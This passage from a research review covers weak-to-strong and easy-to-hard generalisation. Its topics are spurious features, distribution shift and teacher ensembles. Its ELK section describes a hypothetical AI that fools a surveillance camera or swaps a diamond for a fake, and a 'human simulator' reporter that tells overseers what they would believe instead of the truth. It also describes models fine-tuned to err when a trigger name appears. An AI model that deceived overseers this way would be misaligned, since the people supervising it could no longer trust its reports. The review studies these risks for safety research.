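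A similar approach worked for programming. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with a single attempt. The solve rate rose to 10.7% when an evaluator trained on the same introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts.

### Later tests

Kordi and colleagues reached a much less optimistic conclusion. They divided each dataset into ten equal bins by model difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one bin, and tested it on the others. They repeated this with seven Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

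Gains shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training and test bins grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest bin helped with neighbouring bins, but the benefit quickly faded for the harder half of the questions. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

Whether training on easy examples helps with harder ones seems to depend on the training method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on easy planning problems. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved accuracy on harder problems, and reinforcement learning helped most. *MetaLint* (2025) reports a similar result for models that check code against style rules. Plain fine-tuning on easy rules mainly taught the output format. Training the model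 to prefer better answers over worse ones then made it better at detecting violations of harder rules.

Some researchers recommend hard examples instead. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that only the model trained by reinforcement learning on the hardest examples beat the untrained model on a mathematics competition, with 40.0% against 33.3%. The competition has 15 problems, so the difference is one problem.

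Examples can also be too hard. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce, and *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) found little or no improvement from problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models learned from a teacher's feedback on their own solutions. Those trained only on very easy or very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than those trained on a diverse mixture.

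Correct labels on easy examples don't prevent every kind of failure. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested existing easy-to-hard methods on deliberately difficult datasets. The methods did significantly worse when the data had a feature more prominent than truth, when most training examples had the same label, or when some test questions were impossible for the model. On impossible questions, a method may answer confidently when it should signal doubt.

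### Why the results conflict

Kordi and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to human measures of difficulty. If some third-grade questions are very hard for models, a student trained on them has already seen hard examples, so its success on eighth-grade questions is less impressive. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because Hase and colleagues also got good results with a loss-based measure.

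In each set of experiments, the size of the difference in difficulty affects the results. Training on one of ten narrow bins also reveals failures that a split into easy, medium and hard would miss.

Another difference is that Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared it with no training. Suppose a model gets 80% on hard questions without training, and 81% after training on either easy or hard examples. Easy examples would then recover the whole gap between no training and training on hard examples, but that gap is only one percentage point. On ARC, Kordi and colleagues saw almost no gain from training on any difficulty bin, which is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that easy and hard examples worked equally well there.

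The models' starting points also differed. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, which probably left less ability for a few examples to draw out. They also updated every parameter over five passes through the data, which can damage a model's existing abilities. Fine-tuning on MATH's own solutions made all their models worse, so they replaced many of them with correct solutions the models had written. Damage from fine-tuning could explain some of the losses, but not why the losses grew with the difference in difficulty.

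Whether easy examples can replace weak labels may also depend on whether they contain the hard pattern. A student can learn about irony from an overlap review but not from an easy-only one, however accurate the label. A two-step arithmetic problem uses many of the operations in an eight-step one, while a beginner's chess puzzle may contain none of the ideas needed for puzzles rated above 2000.

None of these experiments sorted easy examples in this way. Results on Shin and colleagues' artificial data suggest the distinction matters, because adding easy-only points didn't help their student with hard-only ones.

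*Cog-DRIFT* hints that the content of easy examples matters. It made hard mathematics problems easier by changing their format, for instance to multiple choice, while keeping the mathematics the same. Models solved more of the reformulated problems than of the originals, and training on their successful solutions also improved their performance on the originals. But checking those solutions required the correct answers to the hard problems, which a limited supervisor may not have.

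## When does the student learn a misleading feature from its teacher?

A student is likely to learn a misleading feature when that feature fits the weak labels better than the truth does and the student can easily use it. In the restaurant examples, the easy feature was mostly a valid clue that was sometimes missing. An easy feature can also be spurious, meaning it correlates with the correct label in the training data but doesn't determine it. A teacher that relies on a spurious feature can be confidently wrong on examples where the feature points to the wrong label.

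### Birds and backgrounds

Liu, Dong and Lei study this case in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025). One of their datasets is Waterbirds, in which a model has to tell water birds from land birds. Most of the water birds appear on water and most of the land birds on land. Suppose a weak teacher looks only at the background when it labels the 4,795 training images:

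| Image | Number | Teacher's label | Rule that gives this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | Water bird | Bird or background |
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | Land bird | Bird or background |
| Water bird on land | 56 | Land bird | Background only |
| Land bird on water | 184 | Water bird | Background only |

In the first two rows, the labels fit both rules, so they don't distinguish between them. In the last two, they fit only the background rule. The bird rule matches 4,555 of the weak labels, or 95%, and the background rule matches all of them. With correct labels, the 240 images where bird and background conflict would all support the bird rule instead.

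A real teacher would probably use some of both features. If it mislabelled 40% of the conflicting images, 144 of their labels would support the bird rule and 96 the background rule. Above 50%, more labels would support the background rule. Even below 50%, a student that could predict which images the teacher gets wrong would fit the labels better by copying those errors.

The overlap mechanism offers less protection here. An image in which bird and background agree is like an overlap point and can teach the student about the bird's shape. But every photograph has a background, so there are no hard-only points where shape is the only feature the student can use. To classify a conflicting image correctly, the student has to rely on shape more than on background. Shin and colleagues' detection method wouldn't find these images, because it uses low confidence to identify them and this teacher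 is confident.

### When the two datasets have different mixtures

Liu and colleagues call the conflicting images the minority group. They ask how the student's gain depends on this group's share of the labelled data that trains the teacher and its share of the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student.

Liu and colleagues model the problem as a linear regression. Each input has a core feature, such as the animal in a picture, which determines the correct answer, and a group feature, which indicates whether the background is typical. The teacher and student can both represent the correct answer exactly, but their representations also contain the core feature multiplied by various measurements of the group. The teacher uses at least as many of these measurements as the student. In their example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts. A strong model that has learned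 where these animals live can represent "typical background" simply, while a weaker one needs a more complicated representation.

The teacher trains on a limited number of noisy labels, so it gives some weight to the group measurements by mistake. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of weak labels and its group measurements have nothing in common with the teacher's. The errors are then proportional to

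teacher: p + M(η_t − η_ℓ)²

student: 1 + M(η_u − η_ℓ)²

Here η_ℓ, η_u and η_t are the minority's shares of the teacher's labelled data, the student's unlabelled data and the test data. The number p is one more than the number of group measurements the teacher uses. M is the squared distance between the groups, as the teacher measures it, divided by the noise variance. With p = 2, M = 20 and a balanced test, the formulas give:

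| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.20 | 2.80 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |

When the two shares match, a student with enough weak labels always beats its teacher. As the shares move apart, the student's error grows with the square of the difference between them. In the second row, the student no longer beats its teacher, and adding more weak labels would not change that.

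The last two rows are more surprising. Balancing the student's data makes the student much worse. The student isn't given the teacher's group measurements, so it averages over them, and its own mixture of images determines the average. If that mixture matches the teacher's training data, the student learns the teacher's predictions where they are most reliable, much as a fitted line is most accurate near the average of the data it was fitted to.

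The student inherits more of the teacher's error if the two models measure the group in similar ways, and the best mixture for the student can then differ from the best mixture for the teacher.

The failure in the second row is less certain than the general trend. The formulas appear to describe a single cluster of inputs whose centre moves with the minority share, not two separate groups. With two groups and a student whose features carry no group information, the same calculation gives errors of about 2.1 for the teacher and 1.3 for the student, so the student would still do better than the teacher. A mismatch would still do harm, since balancing the student's data in the last two rows would raise its error from 1.0 to about 3.1.

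The theory also covers only errors that come from limited, noisy data. With unlimited correct labels, the teacher in this model would be perfect, so the theory doesn't describe a teacher that can detect only the background.

### Tests on photographs

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions with five pretrained image models, which gave ten pairs of teacher and student. They froze the models and trained only the final classifier. Besides Waterbirds, they used three datasets with misleading links between age and gender, objects and backgrounds, and pets and scenes (cats indoors and dogs outdoors). In the original training data, the minority made up at most 5% of images.

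When the teacher had trained on balanced data, adding minority images to the student's data increased the gain for 36 of the 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. But when the teacher had trained on the original, unbalanced data, the gain fell for 32 of the 40 as the student's data became balanced. The teacher stayed the same while the student's data changed, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student.

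Label accuracy could explain much of this without the theory. Suppose an unbalanced teacher labels 98% of majority images and 60% of minority images correctly. Its labels are 96% accurate when 5% of the images are from the minority, but 79% accurate when half are. A balanced teacher labels minority images more accurately, so adding them reduces label accuracy less. Adding them also shows the student cases in which bird and background conflict.

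### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group an image belongs to. They train the student on weak labels as usual, keep the images on which it is most confident, and retrain it on those with a different loss:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the student gives to the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the new loss becomes the standard loss, under which a label's influence is 1 − p. Under the new loss, its influence is p^q(1 − p), so labels the student finds very unlikely have much less influence. With q = 0.7, a label given a probability of 0.05 has about 2.4 times as much influence as one given 0.95, compared with 19 times under the standard loss.

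The method beat ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. Average accuracy rose by 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on the age and gender data, 7.5% on the pets and 11.7% on the objects. These are relative improvements, so a 7% rise would take a student from 70% to about 75%. On the Waterbirds group where students were least accurate, accuracy rose by 21.1%. The method's relative improvement in average accuracy on Waterbirds was also five to six percentage points larger than that of Burns and colleagues' confidence loss.

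Choosing confident images raised accuracy more than changing the loss did. Retraining on all the images instead of the confident ones lowered average accuracy by about 2.7 to 5.1 points, while returning to the standard loss lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5.

With an unbalanced teacher and balanced student data, the high-confidence images came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels. So the method discards the images that could in principle separate the bird from the background, which is reasonable because the teacher mislabels many of them. The remaining labels fit both the bird and the background, so which one the student uses depends on what it learned in pretraining. However, for this setting Liu and colleagues searched only among versions that kept at most 60% of the images. A developer who didn't know how the two datasets differed wouldn't know to set that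 limit.

### Unfamiliar data

A teacher can also become unreliable when it labels data unlike its training data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a teacher on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student trained on those labels did worse than its teacher.

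They then tried three datasets with more natural changes, using AlexNet to teach a DINO model. The table gives accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | What changes | Teacher | Student, plain training | Student, RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wild animals) | Camera location | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Time | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
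| ImageNet | Nothing | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

With plain training, the student recovered most of the gap on ImageNet and almost none of it elsewhere.

Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers (three in the table) that differ only in their random initialisation. The student trains on a weighted average of their predictions and adjusts the weights as it learns. At first the weights are equal, and the student trains only on images on which all the teachers agree. Without this warm-up, the student could reduce its loss by giving more weight to whichever teacher's predictions happened to resemble its own untrained ones.

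On the three shifted datasets, average PGR was 0.02 with plain training, 0.10 with equally weighted teachers and 0.16 with RAVEN. Even with RAVEN, more than 80% of the gap remained. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although it had no correct labels.

The harm is less clear for language. When teachers learned preferences about helpfulness and then labelled data about harmlessness, plain training gave a PGR of 0.22, compared with 0.23 when both datasets concerned harmlessness. The student had three times as much training data in the shifted version, which may have hidden some of the harm.

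### Predicting the supervisor

In the examples so far, the misleading feature was in the input, but it could also be the supervisor's own opinion. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might fool the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. The system would need some internal record of this to predict the video accurately, but people watching the video couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

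The owners therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the system's internal information. They train it on simple situations in which people can be confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- **The direct translator** converts the system's information into human terms. If the system records what is at every position in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers accordingly.
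- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

Both reporters fit the data perfectly if people answer every training question correctly, but the human simulator fits better if people make mistakes. "What is true" corresponds to the bird in the earlier bird problem, and "what a person would say" corresponds to the background.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that has even one plausible way to fail. They don't claim that training would usually produce the simulator. They also find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the system has already inferred what is happening.

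Weak-to-strong experiments may understate this problem, because their strong models aren't pretrained to imitate weak ones, while models trained on human text probably learn a great deal about what people say. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copy fewer of the teacher's errors, but that might not hold for human errors. When they made imitation easy by putting the teacher's answer in the prompt, almost all of the student's gain over the teacher disappeared. They suggest that future experiments could use labels from schoolchildren, which would be a much closer test of how models learn from human errors.

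### Is the truth more salient?

The main reply is that truth may be more salient than the supervisor's errors, so a little training draws it out first. Some evidence suggests that truth remains accessible inside a model that gives false answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, could usually still recover the correct answer. But these models were also trained to answer correctly when Bob was absent, which encouraged them to keep representing the truth. A student gets no such training on a kind of question that its teacher always gets wrong.

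More recent tests show that truth isn't always the most salient concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested methods that try to get correct answers from a model without labels for the task. Some used no labels at all, while another trained a probe on the much easier task of judging which of two numbers is larger.

Each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. One solution, chosen at random, had an irrelevant feature: a character in the prompt agreed with it, it had extra punctuation, or it used a different tense. The more salient the feature, the more it harmed performance. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

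A concept that isn't salient may be impossible to find without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Without labels, Llama 70B did no better than guessing. The salience account predicts this result, since a good poem doesn't need to mention the sun.

So salience seems to affect what these methods find, but it can lead them to a misleading feature as easily as to the truth. None of these tests trains a strong student on a weak teacher's labels, so they are only indirect evidence about the human-simulator worry. *Three Concrete Challenges* cites more direct evidence from Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on flawed human supervision can make a language model worse.

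### What the remedies require

A few correct labels are the most reliable remedy if they cover cases in which the two features conflict. A random sample of 100 Waterbirds images contains only about five such cases. A balanced sample contains 50, and last-layer retraining worked for networks that relied on backgrounds because it used balanced data. Correct labels can also make weak labels more useful. Li and Cai prove that, in their linear model, combining correct and weak labels can beat any method that uses correct labels alone. This requires that correct labels are few relative to the complexity of the task and that the best mixture of teachers captures most of the answer. Neither approach helps with questions that no expert can answer, because both need correct labels.

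Other methods need to know which group each example belongs to. A common approach with correct labels is to give minority examples more weight, but with weak labels this can reinforce the misleading feature. In the Waterbirds example, giving both groups equal total weight means counting each conflicting image about 19 times. If the teacher labels images by their background, the share of the weight that supports only the background rule rises from 5% to 50%. Knowing the groups is more useful before the teacher is trained, when a developer can balance its labelled data. Burns and colleagues also note that the bias in weak-to-strong training is usually unknown. For a human supervisor, the minority group would be the questions that people get wrong, which they can't easily list.

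Likewise, more varied data, such as photographs of water birds in deserts and car parks, would help the student only if the teacher labelled it correctly. Liu and colleagues' balanced teachers mostly did so, while their unbalanced ones mostly didn't.

Using several teachers avoids the need for correct labels or known groups, but the teachers must make different mistakes. Suppose three teachers each mislabel 20% of the conflicting images. A majority vote is wrong on about 10% of these images if the teachers' errors are independent, but on 20% if all three mislabel the same ones. Changing only the random starting weights may not produce enough variety, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that it captures the differences between human experts. They also trained teachers on data from different cameras, hospitals or periods. With those teachers, RAVEN's average PGR was 0.10, while plain training left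 the student slightly worse than its teacher.

No method that only compares teachers can remove an error they all share. Li and Cai show that disagreements between teachers can be used to learn how their errors differ, but not what the errors have in common. If every teacher classifies birds by the background, they will all give the water bird on land the same wrong label, and RAVEN's warm-up would treat that image as easy.
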